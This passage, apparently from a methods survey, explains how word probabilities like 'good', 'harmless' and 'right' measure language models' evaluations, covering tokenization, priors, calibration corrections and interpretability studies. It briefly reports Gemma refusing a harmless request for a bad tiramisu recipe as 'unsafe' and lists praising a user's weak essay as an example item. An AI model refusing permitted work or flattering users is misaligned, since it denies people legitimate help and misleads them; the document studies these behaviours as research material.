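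Current models follow instructions far better than these did. Among the models Webson and Pavlick tested without examples, only the one with the most instruction training had accuracy that differed significantly across all types of frame. Their method is still a useful check. If a score for "Is this action harmful?" hardly changes when that question is replaced with one about sports news, the score comes from the answer words and the item rather than the question.

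### Spaces, split words and negation

Most tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, include the space before a word in its token. The word "good" with a leading space, "good" without one, and "Good" are three different tokens, each with its own logit. *Pre-trained Language Models Can be Fully Zero-Shot Learners* (2022) lists how similar such variants are in the model RoBERTa-large, on a scale where 1 means identical. With a leading space, "school" scores 0.77 against "schools" with a leading space, but only 0.74 against "school" without one.

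The right variant depends on the frame. After "is", the most likely form is lower-case with a leading space. After a line break, it may be "Good". If the frame already ends in a space, the token with a leading space no longer fits, and its probability can drop sharply. The safest method is to add up the probabilities of all variants of a word, as Purushothama and colleagues did with "yes", "Yes" and "YES".

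Some words consist of several tokens. A shortcut is to measure only the first one, but this can fail completely. If a tokenizer splits "harmless" into "harm" and "less" and "harmful" into "harm" and "ful", the two words have the same first token, and their log-odds score is 0 for every item. The correct probability is a product:

$$P(\text{harmless}) = P(\text{harm}) \times P(\text{less} \mid \text{harm})$$

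Suppose a model assigns "harm" a probability of 0.02 and, after "harm", assigns "less" a probability of 0.5 and "ful" 0.3. "Harmless" then has a probability of 0.010 and "harmful" 0.006, so the log-odds score is 0.51. To calculate this, the model has to process the text once more with "harm" added.

Liga and colleagues avoided the problem by using only words that are single tokens in all three of their models' tokenizers. An older version of their score used the first token of each of ten positive and ten negative words, without removing duplicates. That list contained both "unjust" and "unjustified", so if a tokenizer split "unjustified" after "unjust", the score would have counted the same token twice.

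The same multiplication could give the probability of a whole sentence about the item instead of a verdict. Chen and colleagues tried this with the full text of the robot's instruction and found it less effective than "True". They suspect that objects in the video make the matching words likely whether or not the robot does anything with them. An apple on the table would make "apple" more probable in "peel the apple" even if nobody peels it. Measuring a single answer word after the item avoids this particular problem.

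Even when its probability is measured correctly, "good" may be the start of a longer phrase, such as "good for the heart" after "Swimming before breakfast is". A researcher can look one token further and count only cases in which the sentence ends after the word. If "good" has a probability of 0.10 and a full stop follows it 20% of the time, "good." has a probability of 0.02. If "bad" has a probability of 0.02 and a full stop follows it half the time, "bad." has a probability of 0.01. The log-odds score falls from 1.61 to 0.69. This correction discards some real approval, since "good for the heart" also recommends swimming, though for health reasons.

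Negation causes the opposite problem. In "is not good", the token after "is" is "not", so a score based only on "good" and "bad" misses the whole phrase. For example, an action might have probabilities of 0.12 for "good", 0.03 for "bad" and 0.10 for "not". If "good" follows "not" 30% of the time and "bad" follows it 5% of the time, "not good" adds 0.03 to the negative side and "not bad" adds 0.005 to the positive side. Counting both phrases lowers the log-odds score from 1.39 to 0.73. The size of this effect can differ between items, since people may describe a mild fault as "not good" and a cruelty as "wrong". Treating "not bad" as equal to "good" is only an approximation, because "not bad" is usually weaker praise.

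### The text around the item

Liga and colleagues measured an answer mass of 2 to 16% in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, using a frame without the word "morally". Adding their two priming sentences before the frame raised the answer mass to between 31 and 63%. Their main score, a difference of probabilities, benefits directly from this increase.

The log-odds score depends less on priming. When the prompt was only the phrase and "is", the answer words received just 2 to 3% of the probability in the 14 models, yet the score was higher for the better version in 94 to 97% of the pairs. A bare frame is therefore enough to get the order right for obvious contrasts. Priming may also shift the word prior, because the two priming sentences contain "good" and "bad", which probably makes these words more likely than the other 26 answer words, and because the last verdict before the item is "bad".

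Instruction-tuned models usually receive text inside a chat template, fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Liga and colleagues left it out, so their results describe how the instruction-tuned models complete a sentence rather than how they answer a user. Chen and colleagues found that adding the template lowered the average correlation with the order of moments in the videos from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface always adds chat formatting, the probability of "True" did worse than written estimates on a second collection of recordings (0.43 against 0.57). The template may shift probability toward words that open a reply and away from the single word that would complete the plain text. A low score with a template is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.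 High scores measured without one may also not describe the assistant that people use.

### Does "good" name one thing?

People call a kind act, a wise precaution and a well-kept hedge "good" for different reasons, so a model's probability for "good" could reflect any of these reasons. Liga and colleagues designed their 227 pairs to test whether models use separate mechanisms for moral judgments or the same ones they use for other judgments.

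| Kind of pair | Number | Better version | Changed word in the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | Avoiding |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Hacking |
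| Epistemic (quality of evidence) | 24 | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain | "severe drought" for "steady rain" |

The five annotators rated how much the difference within each pair was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3, without knowing which kind of pair it was. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs about the other four norms averaged 0.2. None of the phrases contains an answer word, so a model cannot score well by repeating one.

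The researchers then looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, has 512. They ran the sentence about mocking the child, but replaced the output of one head with what the same head had produced for the sentence about comforting the child. The resulting change in the score is the effect of that head on that pair. They repeated this for every head and divided each effect by the total. If e is the effect of head h on pair i, its share is

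$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

For each model, they had already picked ten heads with especially large effects on an older set of moral pairs. If these heads were specific to morality, their share of the effect should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms, so the ratio of the first share to the second should be well above 1. When the frame contained the word "morally", the ratio averaged 1.00 over the 14 models (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it averaged 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The older list of ten words per side gave almost the same ratios, 1.00 and 0.91.

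A ratio of 1 is meaningful only if the ten heads have an effect, and they do. Even without "morally" in the frame, they had four to five times the share of ten randomly chosen heads. With "morally" in the frame, replacing the heads' output with its average over all prompts shrank the gap between the better and the worse version by a median of 23% for moral pairs and 28% for pairs about other norms. Doing the same to random sets of ten heads shrank it by about 1%. So the models use the same heads to judge mocking a child, forgetting a tent and avoiding a host.

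The heads are also involved in evaluating things other than conduct. Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the frame, the ten heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms. Their share was somewhat smaller for pairs about things, such as the harvest, but still four times that of random heads. In these models, which have 1 to 14 billion parameters, a high probability of "good" therefore does not by itself distinguish approved conduct from good fortune.

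Adding "morally" to the frame makes the measure more specific to moral differences, but it still picks up violations of other norms, such as a forgotten tent or a hacked hedge. The median gap rose from 0.71 to 1.00 for moral pairs, barely changed for the other norms (0.68 without the word and 0.69 with it), and fell from 0.64 to 0.37 for descriptive pairs.

The word "morally" can also mislead researchers who look for moral concepts inside a model. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many features, each active on only some texts. Many features that had seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts turned out to respond to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. They were 70 to 99% as active for descriptive phrases followed by "is morally" as for moral ones. When the researchers removed the word, the features' activity on moral phrases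 fell to between 1 and 33% of its earlier level. Anyone who compares "is morally" prompts with prompts that end differently may therefore mistake a feature that detects the word for one that represents a moral concept.

The models contain information about which norm is at stake. After five example sentences, Liga and colleagues ended the prompt with "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words such as "morality", "safety", "manners", "beauty" and "evidence". In every model, the norm that annotators had confirmed was the most likely of the five for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. The models' verdicts also reflect the difference between norms to some extent. In 23 matched cases, the same fault endangers either someone else or only the person who commits it, for example when a driver fails to fasten a child's seatbelt or fails to fasten their own. The gap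 was larger for harm to others in 11 of 28 combinations of model and frame, and smaller in none. A researcher can therefore use one frame to measure approval and another to identify the kind of approval, whereas the score for "good" alone mixes the two.

### Moral value in ratings of grammar and price

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models can distinguish kinds of value when prompted to judge only one. They took 17 descriptions of actions, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and wrote each with different numbers of grammatical errors, making 68 sentences. People and models rated the sentences for morality and for grammar on scales from −10 to 10. The models wrote out their ratings, so the study does not measure word probabilities directly.

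The human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05). The correlation was much higher for several open-weight models, at 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. Qwen2.5 7B's average grammar rating was −3.77 for a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 for a sentence about paying for clean water projects. The proprietary models' grammar ratings did not show this effect.

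Some models' ratings of economic value also correlated with morality. Cho and colleagues placed a watch or a clock of known retail price in the background of each action and asked for the object's economic value. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with the retail price and 0.46 with the morality of the action. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated more strongly with morality (0.73) than with price (0.24).

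Moral content mainly influenced the other ratings, rather than the reverse. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's and at only 0.05 with grammar. When the researchers reversed the part of a model's internal activity that represents moral value, its ratings of grammar and price became more accurate, which suggests that moral content had been interfering with them.

If a model uses the same components for different kinds of evaluation, like the heads in the study by Liga and colleagues, that could explain why moral content affects its other ratings, but not why bad grammar doesn't affect its moral ratings. Perhaps selling fake cancer medicine is a much stronger signal than a missing article. Naming the standard in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model applies only that standard. This matters when "good" is meant to rate a text and not the events in it, because a well-written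 summary of a massacre could score below an equally well-written summary of a charity dinner. Words such as "correct", "proper" and "poor" are especially prone to this problem because they apply to conduct as well as to language or material quality.

### A new word for a model's idea of "good"

The studies so far assume that ordinary English words are suitable names for what a model values. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models form different concepts, and that using a human word for a model's concept hides the difference. As a demonstration, they trained a new word for what the model Gemma itself counts as a good response.

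For each instruction in a dataset, Gemma wrote several responses and scored them. The researchers added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and changed only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. They adjusted these numbers so that asking for a response "you think is [new word]" made the highest-scoring response more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

They then asked for responses that were "extremely" or "extremely not" what the new word describes. Gemma gave the first group an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, it refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest, so for this model a bad response was often an unhelpful one, even if it was harmless.

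The difference of 0.6 points is modest, partly because Gemma gives most responses a 4. The new word also picks up any bias in Gemma's scoring, such as higher scores for effusive language. The comparison is between two extremes of the new word, so it does not measure how far the word differs from plain "good". To find that out, a researcher would have to request "extremely good" responses in ordinary English and compare their scores.

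A follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), gives more direct evidence that words can work differently for models and people. The researchers trained a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One was "lack", a word few people would expect to shorten an answer. Asking the unchanged model for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the request also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

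Across seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change in behaviour. The model's own longer descriptions of those words produced 83%, and the best single-word synonyms produced 39%. These experiments used the words in requests, and a model may treat "good" differently when it reads the word in an instruction than when it predicts the word. The researchers also did not allow the model to produce the new words, so their probabilities can't be measured. Still, the results suggest that one English word often captures only part of a concept, and that a description in the frame, with "yes" and "no" as answer words, may capture more.

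### What "harmless", "good", "right" and "preferred" measure

"Good" is the broadest of these words. Its probability after a description of an action or event reflects how favourably people write about that action or event, whether for reasons of morality, prudence or taste, or because someone was lucky. It therefore suits a measure of general approval. A researcher who wants to measure moral approval has to add a cue such as "morally" and check the result against non-moral items.

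"Right" means that something meets a standard, which may be moral, as in "keeping the promise is right", or factual, as in "the answer is right". It does not apply to events that nobody chose, such as winning a raffle, which is good but neither right nor wrong. For an assistant's response, "right" may track factual accuracy more than anything people would call a value.

"Harmless" means only that something does no damage, so it doesn't measure benefits. People also tend to call something harmless when a listener might suspect otherwise, as with a large spider. Hardly anyone writes that comforting a child is harmless, so the word probably has a low probability after such a phrase for reasons unrelated to harm. "Harmful" probably has a low probability there too, which makes the log-odds score unstable. Asking "Could this hurt anyone?" raises the issue of harm for every item and puts more probability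 on the answer words.

"Preferred" compares options, but a single item followed by "is preferred" doesn't specify the alternative. The model has to infer it from typical text, where the phrase often occurs in technical advice. A better test shows both options and measures the probabilities of their labels, which is also closer to the comparisons used to train reward models. Liga and colleagues tried this with their pairs, and the models chose the better version in a median of 90% of cases. But the ten evaluation heads mattered less consistently. Removing them reduced the preference more than removing any of the random sets of heads did in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for pairs about other norms. So in some models, choosing between options may depend on different components than calling one of them good does.

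By their ordinary meanings, the words should disagree on cases like these:

| Item | Harmless | Good | Right | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a raffle | yes | yes | does not apply | over losing |
| Refusing to share a tiramisu recipe | yes | no | doubtful | not over sharing it |
| Testifying truthfully against a guilty friend | no | mixed | yes | depends on who is asked |
| Praising a user's weak essay | doubtful | mixed | no | sometimes over honest criticism |

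On most items in a typical test set, all four words would give the same ranking. Comforting a child, for example, is harmless, good, right and preferable to mocking one. A model with only a single, general sense of favourable and unfavourable would rank such pairs the same way, and the shared heads make it a real possibility that the model has nothing more specific. To show that "harmless" measures harm, a researcher needs items on which harm and general approval give different rankings, such as the refused and shared recipes. The refused recipe should score lower than the shared one under "good"/"bad". It should score higher under "harmless"/"harmful" only if harmlessness includes the absence of any risk from the recipe itself.

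## The prior probability of a word and how to correct for it

Even an answer word with the right meaning can be probable for reasons unrelated to the item. If a model makes "good" five times as likely as "bad" after almost any phrase, a ratio of four to one after a particular action is hardly a sign of approval. The word prior is the probability of an answer word in a frame regardless of the item, and premise 3 requires that it doesn't produce the result. Researchers have proposed several corrections for the word prior, mostly for classifying texts, and usually call them "calibration". With one frame and two answer words, these corrections change which items count as approved but not the order of the items.

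### Why some words are probable after anything

A model may choose a word more often because it is common in the training text. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories of equal size, and it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The frequency of a category's name correlated at 0.67 with how often GPT-3 chose it. By the same logic, a model choosing between "good" and "atrocious" would lean towards "good", an example from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025).

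Frequency only partly explains a word's prior probability. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters: two that write from left to right and three diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over several rounds. The models had to label sentences with one of two words, from 20 pairs such as safe/unsafe, kind/cruel and circle/square. In many cases, a model gave nearly every sentence the same label. When one word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, the models settled on it in only 7 of 14 cases. A model's bias toward one word, which Guo and Yuan measured before adding any examples to the prompt, predicted which label it would favor in 33 of 45 cases. Researchers therefore have to measure the prior in the model rather than infer it from word counts.

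Examples in the prompt also change the priors. When Zhao and colleagues showed a small version of GPT-3 three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. Newer models are also sensitive to order. Guo and Yuan had five models label sentences as "ancient" or "modern". When the two kinds of example alternated in the prompt, three of the models labelled at least 93% of the sentences "ancient". When the same examples were in a different order, no model labelled more than 17% "ancient".

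The topic of the items can have a similar effect. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) asked the open model GPT-J whether tweets were hateful or neutral. When they replaced the tweet with random English words, the model gave the two labels roughly equal probability. When they used random words from the tweets in the dataset instead, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. A set of items about violence could lower the probability of "good" in the same way, regardless of who does what to whom.

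Finally, synonyms such as "good" and "fine" split probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model also assigns probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and this leaves less for "whirlpool bath". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A.".

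### Four ways to estimate the prior

Each correction estimates the priors of the two answer words, q₊ and q₋, and uses them to adjust the words' probabilities. The corrections differ mainly in the text they use to estimate the priors.

Contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, replaces the item with a content-free input such as "N/A":

$$q_y = P(y \mid \text{N/A}, C), \qquad P'_y \propto \frac{P_y}{q_y}$$

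where y is an answer word and C is the rest of the prompt. After two example reviews and "N/A", GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% of the probability assigned to the two labels. Suppose it then gives a real review 60%. Dividing by the priors yields 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative". The review now counts as negative, because "Positive" was less likely after it than after no review at all.

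The choice of content-free input affects accuracy. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities from three inputs. Dividing by a prior close to zero produces a huge number, so *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) sets a minimum prior of 10⁻¹⁰. It also estimates the priors separately for each order in which the prompt lists the labels.

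Holtzman and colleagues instead measure how much more probable an answer becomes when the model sees the item. Their score, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), is

$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}}(x,y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

where x is the full prompt and x_domain is a short text that indicates only the type of task, usually the end of the prompt. For "The bar closed because", it is "because". For the frame "[action] is", it would be "is". The score for "good" minus the score for "bad" is then the same as a log-odds score corrected with an empty item.

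Domain-context calibration, which Fei and colleagues developed to remove the effect of the topic, uses random words from the test items:

$$q_y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid \text{random text}_j, C)$$

Each random text has as many words as the average item, and the researchers averaged over 20 such texts.

Batch calibration drops artificial inputs altogether. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, average over the real items:

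$$q_y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(y \mid x_i, C)$$

This requires no labels or additional runs of the model, and about ten items are enough for a good estimate. The calculation has two versions, which produce slightly different priors. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) divides by the average probability, as above, whereas *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) describes the method as subtracting the average log-probability. Bhatt and Ivanova's own method also subtracts average log-probabilities, but takes them from about 100 labelled items in which each answer is correct equally often.

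### Gains in older and newer models

The original gains were large, partly because the models were weak at following a prompt. With no examples in the prompt, contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%. With eight examples, the model's accuracy on film reviews was already 95.6%, and the correction lowered it to 95.3%. For the same model, Holtzman and colleagues' score was best or tied for best among the methods they compared on 10 of 16 test sets.

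Later researchers found cases where content-free inputs fail. On three tweet-labelling tasks, Fei and colleagues measured GPT-3's average macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives every category equal weight. It was 47.4 without correction, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with random words from the tweets. Zhou and colleagues tested the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 on 13 tasks and found an average accuracy of 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration, 65.0% with domain-context calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. Many of these tasks involve judging how two texts are related. If "N/A" replaces both a question and its answer, the two texts are identical, which biases the model towards the label for a fitting answer. The correction then adjusts for a bias that isn't present with real items.

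Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Larger and instruction-tuned models usually leaned less towards one answer. The table shows their results on yes/no questions for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, with changes in percentage points.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy (%) | Contextual | Batch | Bhatt and Ivanova |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
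| Arithmetic | Base | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 78.8 | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| Reading comprehension | Base | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 86.6 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Properties of things | Base | 79.0 | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 86.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyday situations | Base | 65.9 | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 75.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

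The base model gained much more from correction than the instruction-tuned one, so correction matters most for base models, where the word measure is also most attractive. But on four-option multiple-choice questions, contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points.

Dividing by the prior can make results worse when answers consist of several tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense had Llama 3.1 8B sort texts from eight datasets into categories with names such as "Business & Finance". Its average macro-F1 was 54.2 without correction and 15.4 with contextual calibration. Short names had much higher priors than long ones, so dividing by the priors made the model choose long names almost regardless of the text. The score rose to 63.5 when the researchers first took the geometric mean of each name's token probabilities and then divided by the corresponding prior.

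### Why the order of the items stays the same

All these results concern verdicts, such as whether a review is positive. Rankings are different. Dividing the two probabilities for an action a by the priors changes its log-odds score to

$$L'(a) = \log \frac{P_+(a)/q_+}{P_-(a)/q_-} = L(a) - b, \qquad b = \log\frac{q_+}{q_-}$$

The frame and the answer words are the same for every action, so b is too. It cancels when a researcher subtracts one action's score from another's:

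$$L'(a) - L'(c) = L(a) - L(c)$$

The correction therefore doesn't change the ranking of items, the gap between any two items, or any correlation with human ratings. This holds for contextual calibration, domain-conditional PMI, domain-context calibration and batch calibration, as long as each uses a single estimate for all items. It also holds for a variant by Zhou and colleagues that subtracts γb instead of b, where the strength γ is chosen on labelled data.

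An experiment by Holtzman and colleagues shows the same thing. They first had models choose the more plausible ending for sentences such as "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The largest GPT-3 chose correctly 85.2% of the time by raw probability and 89.2% with PMI. The researchers then reversed the sentences, so that the model scored the same ending, "the bar closed", after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Both methods were then 83.6% accurate, because PMI divided both probabilities by the same number. The word measure resembles the reversed task because it compares the same answer words after different actions.

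In the invented example of actions A and C, suppose the content-free input gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and "bad" 0.02. Then b is log 5, or 1.61.

| | Action A | Action C | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds score | 1.39 | 2.30 | C |
| Corrected log-odds score | −0.22 | 0.69 | C |
| Share | 0.80 | 0.91 | C |
| Corrected share | 0.44 | 0.67 | C |
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.018 | A |
| Difference after subtracting the priors | 0.01 | −0.062 | A |
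| Difference after dividing by the priors | −0.30 | 0.10 | C |

Action C still scores 0.92 higher than action A on the log-odds scale, but A's score is now negative because the model gives "good" odds of 4 to 1 after A and 5 to 1 after a prompt that names no action. The correction also preserves the order of the shares, but it can change their linear correlation with human ratings because the share is a nonlinear function of the log-odds score.

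A correction thus matters whenever the zero point matters, for example if a researcher wants to know what proportion of actions a model approves of. Zhao and colleagues describe a prompt for which GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive. Moving the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 68% raised accuracy to 94%, so the scores had already ranked the reviews well. Guo and Yuan found 45 cases in which a model gave nearly every sentence the same label, with accuracy near chance. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration rebalanced the two labels in all 45, but accuracy recovered in only 36. In the other nine, once the researchers had subtracted the average, the scores contained no information about the sentences, so no choice of zero point could help.

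Comparisons between words, frames or models also depend on b. Suppose an action scores 1.0 with both "good"/"bad" and "acceptable"/"unacceptable", but b is 1.6 for the first pair and −0.5 for the second. The corrected scores are −0.6 and 1.5. A researcher also can't measure b once and reuse it. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction from one model to another in the same family, it kept at least 80% of its benefits in only 10% of cases. The figure was also 10% for transfers between prompt formats, and 22% for transfers between datasets. Even a correct b sets only the zero point of the scale. The unit varied widely between models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments.

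### When a correction does change the order

The last two rows of the table show one exception. Subtracting the priors from the probabilities changes the difference D by the same amount for every action, so A stays ahead. Dividing by the priors puts C ahead, because the prior of "bad" is a fifth as large as that of "good", which gives "bad" five times the weight. Liga and colleagues used a difference of summed probabilities, so dividing by the priors could reverse their rankings in the same way.

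Word lists are another exception. In the earlier profitable-trick example, the model gave "good" a probability of 0.12, "bad" 0.03, "ethical" 0.001 and "unethical" 0.004. Suppose that after an honest but costly act the probabilities are 0.06, 0.03, 0.004 and 0.001. If the researcher adds the probabilities of the positive words and those of the negative words, the log-odds scores are 1.27 for the trick and 0.72 for the honest act. Dividing each sum by its prior would shift the two scores equally. But if the researcher divides each word's probability by its own prior before adding, with priors of 0.10, 0.02, 0.001 and 0.001, the scores become −0.92 for the trick and 0.61 for the honest act. The rarer words now have as much influence as the common ones. This is an improvement if the researcher wants every word to count, but it creates a new measure rather than just correcting the old one.

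Adjusting for length can also reverse the ranking of actions. If "good" is one token and its opposite is two, taking the geometric mean halves the log-probability of the opposite and leaves that of "good" unchanged. The effect depends on how improbable the opposite is after each action.

The order can also change if b differs between items. Zhou and colleagues describe a version of batch calibration that updates the priors as new items arrive, so early and late items receive different corrections. Correcting each topic separately is riskier. Suppose a model's scores average 3 for acts of charity and −3 for acts of fraud. A careless donation scores 2, and a slightly exaggerated insurance claim scores −2. Calibrating each topic separately changes the donation's score to −1 and the exaggerated claim's to 1, which reverses their order.

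However, a constant correction doesn't remove an influence that varies between items. If "kind" takes half the probability of "good" after phrases about helping but not after phrases about thrift, the score for helping falls by 0.69 on the log-odds scale. Adding "kind" to the positive words corrects this, but subtracting the constant b doesn't.

A different remedy is to reverse the direction of prediction. Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023), in *GEN-Z*, score the text given a description of the label, such as "This is terrible." or "This is amazing.", rather than the label given the text. For an action, the score would be

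$$R(a) = \log P(a \mid \text{description}_+) - \log P(a \mid \text{description}_-)$$

The reversed direction compares probabilities of the same text, so answer words no longer compete. With a single description per label, GPT-J's macro-F1 on film reviews was 69.5 with ordinary prediction, 74.5 with a PMI correction and 80.0 in the reversed direction. The corresponding scores on news topics were 34.8, 54.6 and 64.9. On emotions, the PMI correction scored slightly higher than the reversed direction, at 31.4 against 30.3.

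By Bayes' rule, if a model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the reversed score R(a) would equal the ordinary score L(a) minus the constant b, and both scores would rank actions the same way. Any differences between the two rankings therefore show that the model's probabilities are inconsistent. Kumar and colleagues used only base models, because developers train instruction-tuned models mainly to predict an answer from a text, rather than a text from an answer.

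### Could the prior contain learned values?

Subtracting b treats everything a model predicts in an empty frame as irrelevant. Suppose developers train a model to be more forgiving, and its log-odds score rises by 1 after every action and after "N/A". Subtracting b would erase the whole change, even though training really did change how the model evaluates actions.

Priors can contain useful information. Holtzman and colleagues found that raw probability beat PMI on a set of easy science questions for every size of GPT-3, by 73.5% to 63.3% for the largest. Many correct answers were stock phrases, so their high prior probability helped. But a prior can also be right by luck. On a set of yes/no questions, choosing whichever word was more probable without the question was 62.2% accurate for two sizes of GPT-3, better than any other method. For the other two sizes, the opposite word was more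 probable, and the same strategy was 37.8% accurate.

Guo and Yuan's results are also evidence against inferring a model's values from its priors. With eight alternating examples, four of their five models labelled nearly every sentence "kind" rather than "cruel". All five also labelled every sentence "circle" rather than "square", so the lean towards "kind" need not reflect a charitable disposition. One of the diffusion models leaned towards "safe" without examples and entirely towards "unsafe" with four or more, which is hard to reconcile with a stable value.

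Content-free inputs are not neutral. Fei and colleagues found that correcting GPT-J with "N/A" left it biased towards positive verdicts on sentiment tasks. This would happen if the model treated "N/A" as mildly negative and the correction overcompensated. The problem is greatest with domain-context calibration, which estimates the prior from random words in the items. If every item describes an act of charity, those words may make "good" very likely because people approve of charity. Removing that prior also removes the approval the acts share, leaving only a measure of how they rank against one another.

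A researcher can separate a model's lean towards a word from its lean towards approval by asking both "Is this good?" and "Is this bad?" and calculating the log-odds of "yes" against "no" for each. A general lean towards "yes" raises both scores, while approval raises the first and lowers the second. If the scores are 1.5 for "good" and 0.5 for "bad", approval is half their difference, 0.5, and the lean towards "yes" is half their sum, 1.0. If a model became more forgiving in general, the approval score would still reflect the change. The method assumes that the model handles both questions equally well, and Purushothama and colleagues' experiments with reworded questions show that this isn't guaranteed.

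Researchers can also correct for a word's prior probability by fine-tuning the model. *Beyond Performance* (2024) compares prior corrections with fine-tuning on 16 labelled examples. Fine-tuning can change the order of the items as well as the zero point, but some of the preferences it reveals may come from the labels.

### Calibration in the strict sense

Zhao and colleagues compare their calibration method to zeroing a weighing scale before use, and point out that statisticians use the word "calibration" differently. In the strict statistical sense, it is the match between a stated probability and how often the judgment is right. If a well-calibrated classifier assigns 90% probability to each of 100 verdicts, about 90 of them should be correct.

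The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts N verdicts into M bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the proportion of correct verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

where n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability p_i of an outcome and what turned out to be true, with y_i equal to 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not:

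$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score. If a classifier is 95% confident in ten verdicts and seven are right, its ECE is 0.25 and its Brier score is 0.27. Lowering its confidence to 70% would reduce the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.21. A classifier that assigns 50% to everything in a balanced test also has an ECE of 0, although it is useless. Its Brier score is still 0.25, because the Brier score also depends on how well the classifier tells the cases apart.

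The probability of "good" after an action is the chance that the word comes next, so 0.12 does not mean the action has a 12% chance of being good. To test either this probability or the share of "good" as a measure of whether the action is good, a researcher has to name a standard for the right answer, such as the verdict of most annotators. Safety classifiers have such a standard built in. They are language models trained to label a user's message or an assistant's reply, typically as "safe" or "unsafe". Their probability of "safe" is the share S, with "safe" as the positive word and "unsafe" as the negative one.

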